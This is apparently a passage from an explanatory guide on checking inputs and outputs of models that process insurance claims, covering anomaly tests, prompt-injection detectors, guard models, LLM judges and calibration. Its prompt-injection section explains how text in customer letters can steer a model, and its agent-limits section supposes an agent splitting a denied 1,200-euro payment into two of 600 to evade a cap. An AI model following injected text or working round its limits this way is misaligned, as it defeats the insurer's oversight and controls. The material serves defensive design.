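If new claims resemble the training data, about 5% of ordinary ones will exceed the cutoff. That is 500 of the insurer's 10,000 claims a month, which would take 67 hours to review, more than a quarter of its staff's available time. A cutoff at the 99th percentile would stop only about 100 ordinary claims, but it would let more strange ones through. Neither percentage measures how many strange claims the test catches. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) applied such a gate to river data in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, and it flagged every case at ten new stations.

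The method works best when the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) lists this as a limitation, along with errors in estimating the covariance. Household claims may not form such a cloud. If most are either small leaks or large floods, the average falls between the two groups, where there are hardly any claims, and a strange claim there gets a low distance.

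### Distances between learned representations

Photographs are harder to put into the formula than invoice totals or hours. A neural network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, called a learned representation, before its last layer produces an answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to average the representations for each class in the training data and then measure the Mahalanobis distance from a new image's representation to the nearest average.

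This extends the test to images and text, but the network has learned only the features that helped with its original task. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning it rated a random dog as more unusual than a random image from the familiar classes about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The network's original task had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. Similarly, a network that has learned to tell burst pipes from slow leaks may represent a scorched ceiling and a damp one with similar features.

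Even when the representation contains the difference, hundreds of irrelevant dimensions can obscure it. In tests on four larger networks, keeping only the most useful dimensions raised the Mahalanobis score by over 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those dimensions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image did not suit another. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the representations also vary in overall size much more than the method assumes, and proposes rescaling them.

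Using the model's uncertainty instead does not solve the problem. Across 14 image models, Li and colleagues set cutoffs that let 95% of familiar images through, and on average over 60% of unfamiliar ones also passed. They conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs with a model trained only on familiar ones is a flawed approach. Their evidence is strongest for entirely new categories. The two-feature test may still help catch odd invoices, but their results mean that passing it is weak evidence that a claim is familiar. If the insurer knows that its model cannot judge fire damage, it should exclude fire claims with an eligibility rule rather than rely on the distance to find them.

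### Text that acts as an instruction

The insurer might also use a language model to read letters and invoices and copy the facts into the claim form. Unlike a number in a field, text in those documents can be taken as instructions by the model. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

A language model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's letter as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, so it may follow a sentence in the letter as if the insurer had written it. Programmers can mark a value as data that a database must never execute, but a language model has no such boundary between instructions and data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, only reduce its likelihood and impact.

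An input classifier can reduce the risk of prompt injection. It is usually a small model that scores incoming text by its resemblance to known injections. It can recognise familiar patterns but has trouble with harmless text that looks similar. For example, it may wrongly flag a customer's message that says "please ignore my first invoice and use this one" because that is also an instruction.

Independent tests show how much these classifiers differ. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 detectors on data from two simulated environments for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. To count false alarms, Liu replayed the correct steps for each agent task without any attack, so every alarm was false. Liu then set each detector's threshold to allow 1% false alarms and measured the percentage of injections it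 caught. Results for six of the detectors follow.

| Detector | False alarms at default setting, AgentDojo / τ-bench | Caught at 1% false alarms, AgentDojo / τ-bench / BIPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 / 0.7 | 82.2 / 100.0 / 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 / 0.0 | 73.8 / 90.8 / 3.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 / 0.0 | 69.4 / 57.9 / 10.4 |
| Prismor | 6.5 / 46.2 | 72.2 / 15.2 / 4.0 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 / 11.0 | 2.1 / 52.7 / 95.1 |
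| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 / 66.9 | 0.5 / 10.1 / 0.7 |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but that result alone is a poor reason to choose it, because its training data included over a thousand full BIPIA inputs. The training data also included most of the attack texts used in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those attacks no more often than new ones. Detectors seem to work on inputs in the same form as their training examples, so an insurer should test them on its own letters and invoices.

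False alarms also add up when a task has several steps. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. On a different collection of texts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a false alarm rate of 4.2% for ProtectAI's detector, but the detector caught 8% of the injections hidden in outside content. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks and raised false alarms on 82.4% of harmless inputs.

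A detector with a good overall score can still block many harmless texts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 blocked about a third of the harmless texts on security-related subjects. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They chose those texts to provoke false alarms, so the figure does not predict the false-alarm rate for ordinary correspondence.

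The false alarm rate on ordinary post matters because nearly all of it is harmless, which is why *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends comparing detectors at a fixed, low false alarm rate. Suppose ten of the insurer's 10,000 claims contain a hidden instruction. A detector that catches 82% of them with a 1% false alarm rate would stop about 108 claims, including eight real attacks. With a 30% false alarm rate, it would stop about 3,000 harmless claims, which would take 400 hours to review.

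Liu regards the measured catch rates as upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker could adapt to the detector. Limits on permissions are therefore still needed. David C endorses the principle that when a language model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A customer cannot approve payments, change a policy or open other customers' files, so the model that reads her letter should not be able to either. The model can fill in the fields of one claim, and ordinary software checks them. A hidden instruction could still produce a false entry and perhaps one wrong payment, but it could not empty the insurer's account.

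### What happens to a stopped claim

The response to a failed check should depend on who can fix the problem. If a date is missing, the customer can supply it. If a claim is complete but falls outside the model's intended use, more information from the customer won't help, so a person should decide it. Sometimes a simpler rule is enough. For example, if a photograph is unusable but the invoice is for 60 euros, the insurer might pay based on the policy and invoice alone. The system can reject outright only duplicates and files that contain no claim, because the insurer's policy requires a person to make any decision to refuse a real claim.

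A suspected hidden instruction should also go to a person, since the customer may have forwarded a document without knowing what was in it. Refusing such inputs automatically saves work but turns away some customers who did nothing wrong. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a second model that could refuse suspicious requests instead of leaving them for human review. The share of traffic sent to human review fell from 68.5% to 38.6%, but the share of harmless requests refused without human review rose from 1.51% to 4.73%.

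Checks can break, so the organisation has to decide in advance what happens when they do. A process fails closed if it stops when a check is unavailable, and fails open if it continues to handle cases without the check.

In the insurer's figures, the forged-invoice check stops 150 forged claims in every 10,000, and each would cost 500 euros. Running without the check costs an average of 7.50 euros per claim. If the output check still works and its errors are independent, only 30 more forged claims get through, and the average falls to 1.50 euros. Having a person review every claim would cost 25 euros each, and a day's 500 claims would take 67 hours. Holding claims until the check works again is best if the delay costs less than the expected fraud, which seems likely for an hour but not for a month.

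That calculation holds only if fraudsters don't know about the outage. If they can notice or cause it, they can exploit a system that fails open. Failing closed is also safer when the harm is irreversible, but it can be dangerous when delay causes harm, as with a hospital alarm.

| Check | Usual response to a stopped claim | If the check breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Format, range and missing fields | Ask for a correction | Hold claims |
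| Permission | Remove the field and continue | Hold claims |
| Eligibility | Send to a person | Hold claims, then send the urgent ones to a person |
| Resemblance to training data | Send to a person | Hold briefly, then pay only small claims automatically |
| Hidden instructions | Send to a person | Have clerks enter the facts without the language model |

These arrangements help only if someone notices the fault, and a broken check may pass every claim. If the resemblance test normally stops 5% of claims but stops none of 500 in a day, it has almost certainly failed. The insurer can also submit a bad test claim each morning and confirm that the check stops it.

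### Who gets stopped more often

An input check can have a low false alarm rate overall and still stop one group far more often than another. Suppose customers writing in a second language make 980 of the 9,800 genuine claims and account for 49 of the forged-invoice check's 98 false alarms. Their false alarm rate is 5%, nine times the 0.56% rate for everyone else.

To measure this, the insurer needs the true outcome for each group, both for stopped claims and for a random sample of those that passed. The share of claims stopped is not enough. *Retinograd-AI*, which describes a tool that judges the quality of retinal images, reports that the tool accepted 39.0% of images from patients under 15 and 82.5% from those aged 30 to 50. By ethnicity, it accepted 67.7% for Asian and mixed patients and 80.2% for White patients. Some of the rejected images may have been worse, perhaps because children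 move more. Only a comparison with human graders within each group would separate bad images from false alarms. The comparison also needs enough cases from small groups to be reliable.

The US General Services Administration (GSA) more directly tested five products that verify identity from a photo ID and a selfie. According to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024), about 4,000 people took part, and preliminary results showed that one product wrongly rejected Black participants at a higher rate. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reported that the two best products had similar results across groups but still wrongly rejected 10.5% and 14.3% of people. GSA also planned to examine which step caused the rejections and whether older or cheaper phones made them more likely. The insurer should likewise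 record which step caused each stop, and count the customers who give up after it asks for a better photograph.

Tests for unfamiliar inputs are especially prone to this problem, because people who are rare in the training data tend to look unusual. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) suggests two other causes in facial images: wrong labels and irrelevant features that vary a lot within a group, such as hats. In the simulations of *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024), every type of detector, including those designed to be fair, was prone to disadvantaging the underprivileged group.

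One remedy is a separate cutoff for each group, but this may conflict with discrimination law, and it means the model decides more cases of a kind it has rarely seen. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites an Australian study in which a system trained on images from a Chinese population raised more false alarms for Aboriginal patients than for others. Collecting and testing more claims from the affected customers is slower but addresses the cause. Meanwhile, reviewers can take these customers' stopped claims first, so that a false alarm delays a claim by hours instead of weeks.

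## Checking outputs before they take effect

After the kitchen claim passes the input checks, the model scores it and the software proposes to pay 480 euros. A language model then drafts the letter to the customer, and an agent may enter the payment in the accounts. Each of these outputs can be wrong in a different way.

When a check finds an error, the software can correct it, block the output or escalate the case to a person. It can correct the error only if it can work out the right answer, as it can for a sum. It can block an output without knowing the right answer, but the customer then has to wait for a better one. If a check can show only that an output might be wrong, the case should go to a person.

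| Check | Error it finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | A missing field or the wrong type of value | Ask the model again, then escalate |
| Arithmetic | A wrong total | Correct |
| Business limit | A payment above the policy's limit | Block and escalate |
| Action limit | A step outside the agent's task | Block, and let the agent try a permitted step |
| Source support | A statement with no basis in the file | Correct the letter or escalate |
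| Guard model | Abusive or prohibited text | Block and redraft |
| Model judge | An answer that looks wrong to a second model | Escalate |

### Rules for format, sums and limits

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the type of value in each. If the model returns "about 480" where the payment system expects a number, the software can prompt the model again. These failures are fairly common. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge one another's work, and about 9.7% of the verdicts had missing or mismatched fields.

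Arithmetic errors are the easiest to correct. If the plumber charged 320 euros for labour and 160 for parts, and the proposal says 840, the software can add the two lines and change the total to 480.

If a payment would exceed a business limit, such as the maximum set by a policy, the software must not send it. It shouldn't reduce the payment to the limit either, because that would refuse part of the claim. The check therefore blocks the payment and escalates the claim.

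Such rules give the same result every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A rule can work as written and still omit the case that matters. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 text patterns meant to stop dangerous actions by software agents, such as deleting a database. The patterns missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of two collections that their developers had used to improve them. They missed 46 of 87 (52.9%) in a third collection, which covered cloud systems and other subjects that the rules did not target. An insurer that starts to cover storm damage should expect similar gaps in rules written for water damage.

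### Limits on what an agent may do

An agent can do harm before anyone reads its final answer, so its limits have to apply to each action. *ActGov* (2026) describes a check that allows an action only if it falls within the minimum permissions for the task and breaks none of the organisation's policies. For the kitchen claim, the agent might have permission to read one file and make one payment to the account on record, but not to change the account number.

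Many of these checks are short. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small pieces of ordinary code that check the proposed action against the current state of the database. An insurer's version could confirm that the claim is still open and unpaid. In the paper's tests, these checks raised the share of tasks the agent completed correctly, because the actions they blocked would have silently corrupted the records.

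The designs differ in what happens after the software blocks an action. In *Agentao* (2026), the software allows an action, denies it or asks a person. In *Sapien* (2026), it returns the denial to the agent, which can look for a permitted alternative. This spares people repeated approval requests, but it works only if the limits cover the whole task. If the agent may not pay more than 1,000 euros at a time, it could respond to a denied payment of 1,200 by making two of 600, so the insurer also needs a limit on the total for each claim.

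*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) identifies four features of agents that make the theory behind monitors for ordinary programs harder to apply. An action can carry data of any size, untrusted content can steer what the agent proposes, some effects are irreversible, and some policies depend on a judgement that may be mistaken. For example, a check can enforce "pay only the account on record" with a simple comparison, but a check for "pay only genuine invoices" is only as reliable as the judgement of which invoices are genuine.

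### Testing a letter against its sources

A language model can write a fluent letter that promises something the policy does not contain. A source-support check looks for such statements by comparing the letter with the documents behind it. Suppose the draft reads: "Your policy covers burst pipes up to 5,000 euros. We will pay your plumber's invoice of 480 euros by Friday." The check has four steps:

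1. Split the letter into separate claims: the policy covers burst pipes, the limit is 5,000 euros, the invoice is for 480 euros, and payment will arrive by Friday.
2. Find the passages in the policy, the invoice and the file that bear on each claim.
3. Have a model estimate the probability that each passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is.
4. Keep the best probability for each claim, and judge the letter by its weakest claim.

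*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) writes the last two steps as a single score, which it applies to whole sentences:

S = 1 − minⱼ max_d P(d entails rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is one sentence or claim and d is one of the documents. If the highest probabilities for the four claims are 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.05, S is 0.95. The check flags the letter because no document in the file supports its promise of payment by Friday. The software can then delete the promise or send the letter to a clerk.

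Splitting the text into claims seems to be the more reliable part. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) examined 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original, but another 13 made no sense on their own. A checker cannot test a claim like "it covers this" without knowing what "it" and "this" refer to.

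Judging a letter by its weakest claim is strict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) applies the same principle within a claim, which counts as supported only if all of its parts are. This strictness makes false alarms more likely in longer letters. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, independently of one another, it will stop 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of faultless letters that contain ten claims.

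Published scores sometimes make comparing claims with evidence look easier than it is. Test sets often contain errors that researchers planted or asked a model to invent, and these are easier to find than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on a set with prompted errors. It reached only 66% to 69% on two sets of errors that models had made unprompted, one of which was their own collection of 3,224 answers. A supplier's test on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on an insurer's real letters.

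Support checkers can also flag the wrong kind of problem. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, ran the checker Lynx on 2,989 answers. Lynx caught nearly all the invented content, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, depending on the version of the assistant. It also marked incomplete answers and refusals as failures. The researchers used a second model, from a different model family, to sort the flags.

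The most important claim in an output may be the hardest to check. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and the overall scores did not show this difference. The insurer should therefore measure its checker's accuracy on each kind of claim separately, because "the policy covers this damage" matters more than the date of the plumber's visit.

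Even a perfect support check will pass a letter that repeats a forged invoice, because it compares the letter with the file. It also tests only what the letter contains, so it can pass a draft that leaves out the deadline for a complaint. A schema that requires the deadline is a better control for that omission.

Some systems repair a draft instead of stopping it. McKinsey describes a loop in which a checker finds faults and a corrector rewrites the text until it passes or reaches a set number of attempts. A person then reviews any cases still in doubt. Repair works well for a stray promise about Friday, but it is riskier when the decision depends on the unsupported sentence, because a rewrite can make the letter match the file without anyone checking whether the decision was right.

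### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe according to a list of prohibited categories. Meta introduced an early example, Llama Guard, in 2023. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is instead a toolkit that lets programmers add their own rules to an application. Newer guard models perform much better than the first Llama Guard, but they still make many errors.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 sets of prompts, reasoning and final responses in English and Chinese. On the final responses, the first Llama Guard had an F1 score of 34.7%, and the best model, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had 86.1%. YuFeng missed 10.6% of the unsafe responses and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. Three large language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, so some labels may be wrong. YuFeng was also poor at quoting the words that made a response unsafe,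 so a reviewer who receives its flag may have to read the whole response to find the problem.

How well guard models work also depends heavily on the subject. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on examples derived from over 150 policy documents. On financial risks such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering, their catch rates ranged from zero to 86%. One model that caught nothing was the smaller version of ShieldGemma, which Google designed to detect sexual, dangerous, hateful and harassing content rather than financial risks.

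An insurer can use a guard model to stop an abusive letter. A high score on tests for guard models is not evidence that the model can recognise a wrong payment, because none of their categories covers payment errors.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose language model that evaluates another model's output. The insurer could give it the claim, the policy and the proposed payment, and ask whether the payment is right. A judge can catch errors that no rule or category describes, but its own error rates vary enormously.

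In a study by Jain and colleagues, language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and human experts marked the feedback from six models as valid or invalid. Yang had judges decide whether to stop 560 dangerous and 379 harmless agent actions. The table gives the judges' error rates.

| Judge | Task | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single model (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on programs | Over 75% | Under 4% |
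| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on programs | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| Any 4 of 14 models can reject (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on programs | 69.1% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Yang) | Agent actions | 10.5% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Yang) | Agent actions | 3.8% | 20.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Yang) | Agent actions | 17.0% | 1.1% |

The models in the first three rows are older, but the tasks also differ. A command that deletes a database is easy to recognize as dangerous. The judge has to work out what is wrong with a program before it can reject bad advice about it, and it tends to accept advice that sounds reasonable. Deciding whether a plumber's account fits the photographs seems closer to judging advice about a program.

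Even with a panel of 14 models, Jain and colleagues caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback by simple majority vote. Rejecting feedback when at least four models voted against it raised this to 30.9%, but they needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

A new version of a model can judge very differently from the old one. In the two Sonnet rows, Sonnet 5 stopped far fewer harmless actions than Sonnet 4.6 but missed over four times as many dangerous ones. In Yang's main test, the supplier also answered 50 of 112 batches with a version of another model that Yang had not requested. An insurer that uses a judge should record which version produced each verdict and repeat its tests when the version changes.

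### Why most flags can be wrong

Bad outputs are usually rare, and this affects what a flag means. Suppose the insurer produces 10,000 letters and 0.5% of them, or 50, contain a serious error. A check catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 1% of the other 9,950. It catches about 48 bad letters and stops about 100 good ones. The share of flags that are right is:

(0.005 × 0.95) / (0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.32

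About one flag in three is correct, although the check sounds very accurate. Catching every bad letter would raise the share of correct flags only to 33%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 83%.

An output check's flags tend to be right more often in tests than in use, because bad examples are so common in test sets. In the test by Wu and colleagues, 45% of the final responses were unsafe, and about 83% of YuFeng's flags were right. If only 0.5% of letters were bad and its error rates stayed the same, YuFeng would stop about 1,470 good letters for every 45 bad ones it caught, so only 3% of its flags would be right.

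If the first check blocks the letters it flags, 100 customers wait unnecessarily. If it sends them for review instead, 148 reviews at 8 minutes each take about 20 of the insurer's 240 hours a month. Reviewing YuFeng's flags would take about 200 hours.

A second check that reads only the flagged letters can reduce this work, as in the Zanzibar study. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones. About 43 true flags and 10 false ones remain, so about four in five flags are now correct. But the second check also releases about five bad letters that the first check caught.

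### When two checks fail together

The insurer can instead stop every letter that either check flags. This catches more errors, but as with the forged invoices, how many more depends on how much the two checks' misses overlap. Two checks that each miss 5% of bad letters will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent and 5% if they miss exactly the same letters. With 50 bad letters a month, an average of one would get through every eight months if the errors are independent, and 20 if they overlap completely.

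A second check also adds false alarms. If each check independently stops 1% of good letters by mistake, the two together stop 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%. Even in the best case, the second check catches two or three more bad letters and stops about 98 more good ones.

Input and output classifiers can easily end up with the same blind spots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. If the input classifier can't parse the text, the output classifier probably can't either, and miss rates from English tests don't apply to them.

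Most real pairs fall between the two extremes. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses, the share that both checks miss is:

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Yang measured how often two checks missed the same action among the 560 dangerous ones. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, so their errors were correlated (φ of about 0.43). The text patterns missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if the errors were independent.

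With a correlation (φ) of 0.43 between their misses, 2.3% of errors would get past both of the insurer's checks, compared with 0.25% if the misses were independent. A second judge would therefore only about halve the number of errors that get through, while a rule check with the same miss rate might nearly eliminate them.

The result for rules is encouraging but uncertain. Only seven actions got past both the patterns and the judge, but Yang's statistical tests did not establish that the two checks' errors were independent. No one in the study tried to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, leaving only the judge to catch it.

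Adding more rules does not necessarily help either. When Yang added a set of patterns for cloud systems, the rule check on its own missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but it caught none that had got past a panel of three judges. The useful measure of a new check is therefore how many errors it catches that the existing checks miss.

The count also depends on what happens to doubtful cases. One judge in the study missed 1.4% of the 560 dangerous actions if the 47 it referred to a person are counted as caught. If nobody was there to review those 47, its miss rate was 9.8%. An insurer should count an escalation as a catch only if a reviewer will see the case and decide it correctly.

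There is only weak evidence that using a different company's model as the judge prevents shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. This is a particular problem for judges, because a judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct. The insurer may therefore gain less independence than it expects by buying two of the best models.

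Some pairs of models still share fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure how much the writing of 38 models had in common, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten sets of questions. After allowing for chance, errors overlapped about half as much in the pairs whose writing differed most as in the pairs whose writing differed least. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The insurer can use such a measure to choose candidates, but it still has to count the errors in its own letters that both models miss.

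### A wrong answer that breaks no rule

Suppose the pipe under the kitchen sink had leaked slowly for years, which the policy excludes. The customer didn't know this and wrote "burst pipe" on the form. The plumber's invoice says only "replaced pipe". The software proposes to pay 480 euros, which is the right total and within the limit. Every statement in the letter agrees with the file, and the guard model flags nothing as offensive. A second model, given the same file, also recommends payment.

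The payment passes these checks but is still wrong. Each check compares the output with a rule, a category or the file, and none of those shows whether the old pipe was corroded, which decides the claim. Another check of the same kind won't help, but a reviewer can phone the plumber and ask.

In other cases the file is complete but applying the rule requires judgement. A policy might require customers to take "reasonable care" of their homes. The insurer could write a temperature rule for a customer who turned off the heating and went away for three weeks in January, but whether that was reasonable care may depend on the forecast, the age of the pipes and what the customer knew. Burt and colleagues note that legal liability also often depends on context.

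These are the cases for human review, but no output check can pick them out because they look like correct payments. The insurer gets 10,000 claims a month and has time to review 1,800. It has to rely on p to choose which of the claims that passed every check to review.

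## Whether the model's confidence score can be relied on

To choose claims for review, the insurer needs p to rank them, so that invalid claims tend to get higher values than valid ones. It may also need p to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 12% of the claims scored 0.12 are invalid. A score can have either property without the other. The table shows three possible scores for the same 1,000 claims, 100 of which are invalid. The AUROC column measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen invalid claim scores higher than a randomly chosen valid one, with ties counting as half.

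| Score | 900 valid claims | 100 invalid claims | AUROC | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 0.60 | All 0.90 | 1.00 | No: none of the claims at 0.60 is invalid |
| B | All 0.10 | All 0.10 | 0.50 | Yes, but every claim looks the same |
| C | 784 at 0.02, 116 at 0.42 | 16 at 0.02, 84 at 0.42 | 0.86 | Yes |

Whether the insurer needs calibration or only good ranking depends on how it sets its threshold. Ranking is enough if it sends the 1,800 highest-scoring claims to reviewers each month, or if it sets the threshold by counting errors among claims that people have checked. A threshold based on costs needs calibration, because it multiplies p by an amount in euros. With score A, such a rule would send all 1,000 claims for review, since a 60% chance of losing 500 euros is an expected loss of 300 euros, and a review costs 25 euros.

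### Testing the score on checked claims

To test calibration, the insurer draws 1,000 claims at random, including ones the software would pay, and has reviewers investigate them all to establish their true status. This takes 133 hours of reviewer time. The claims reviewers have already examined are not a representative sample, because most of them had high scores.

The insurer then groups the claims by score and builds a reliability table, which compares each score with the share of claims in that group that turned out to be invalid. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model's raw scores take only three values.

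| Raw score | Claims | Invalid | Share invalid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ranking is good, but every score is too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each row:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.046

If the insurer pays every claim with a raw score under 0.10, the scores imply that 2.5% of those payments, or 200 of 8,000 a month, will be wrong. The actual number is 460, and the 260 extra wrong payments cost 130,000 euros a month.

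The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score s and the outcome y, where y is 1 for an invalid claim and 0 for a valid one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (s − y)²

A valid claim scored 0.40 adds 0.16 to the sum, and an invalid claim with the same score adds 0.36. Dividing the total of 95 by the 1,000 claims gives a Brier score of 0.095, where lower is better.

ECE doesn't measure how well the scores rank the claims. A model that gave every claim in this sample a score of 0.146, the overall share of invalid claims, would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.125, worse than the insurer's 0.095. ECE also depends on how the tester groups the scores. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score for this reason, and because forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. But the Brier score combines ranking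 and calibration in one number, so it doesn't show which is at fault. The insurer should look at both measures and at the table.

It should also look at the counts. The first row contains only ten invalid claims, so the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 4%.

### Correcting the scores

If a score ranks well but is poorly calibrated, the insurer can convert it into a better probability without retraining the model. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve that has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

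p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)), where z = ln(s / (1 − s))

Fitting the curve to the 1,000 checked claims gives values of about 0.87 for a and 0.40 for b. The raw scores of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40 become 0.03, 0.10 and 0.51. Because only two numbers have to be estimated, a few hundred labelled claims can be enough, provided that dozens of them are invalid. However, the curve has a fixed shape, so it can't match every group exactly. Here it gives the middle group 0.10, although 12% of those claims were invalid.

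Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of invalid claims never falls as the score rises. It replaces each score with the observed share, and merges neighbouring scores whose shares are out of order. If 24 of 200 claims scored 0.05 were invalid (12%) and 9 of 100 scored 0.06 were (9%), it would give all 300 a value of 11%. In the insurer's sample nothing is out of order, so the three scores become 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50. Because the method is so flexible, it will also follow chance patterns in a small sample. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 1,000 labelled cases.

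The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also lists temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, and histogram binning, which replaces the scores in each group with the share of that group's predictions that were correct. Whichever method the insurer uses, it has to test the result on claims it didn't use for fitting. The isotonic correction, for example, has an ECE of zero by construction on the 1,000 claims used to fit it.

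Recalibration cannot fix a score that ranks claims badly, because it gives the model no new way to tell one claim from another. In the example, it lowers the Brier score only from 0.095 to 0.091. Recalibration can still change which model is worth buying. In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues studied models that hand uncertain cases to people, and found that simple, decades-old models could outperform complex ones that were poorly calibrated.

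The isotonic correction produces the same split of claims as the insurer's original figures. From here on, p means the corrected score.

### Confidence in a language model's answer

The insurer's language model is a harder case. If it reads the plumber's invoice and reports that a pipe burst, the insurer wants to know how likely that reading is to be right. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) includes four common sources of such a confidence score among its baselines.

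| Method | How it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probability the model gave to the words of its answer | Access to those probabilities, which suppliers often withhold | Changes with the text before the answer |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | A line in the prompt | Often too high |
| Agreement | Repeats the question and counts how often the most common answer appears | Several times the computation | The same mistake can recur every time |
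| Trained error predictor | Learns from answers that people have marked right or wrong | Labelled answers and, for some designs, access to the model's internal values | Less reliable on unfamiliar cases |

A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model assigns a probability to each one it produces. These probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five fairly small open models and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. With the original prompt, the scores also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.757 compared with 0.568. The models' stated confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, so whether token scores or stated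 confidence looked better depended on the prompt.

Confidence scores are also harder to rely on when a model reasons in writing. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the reasoning already contains "the answer should be C", that sentence biases the probability of the final C.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant tends to worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, while the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities rose by 13.1.

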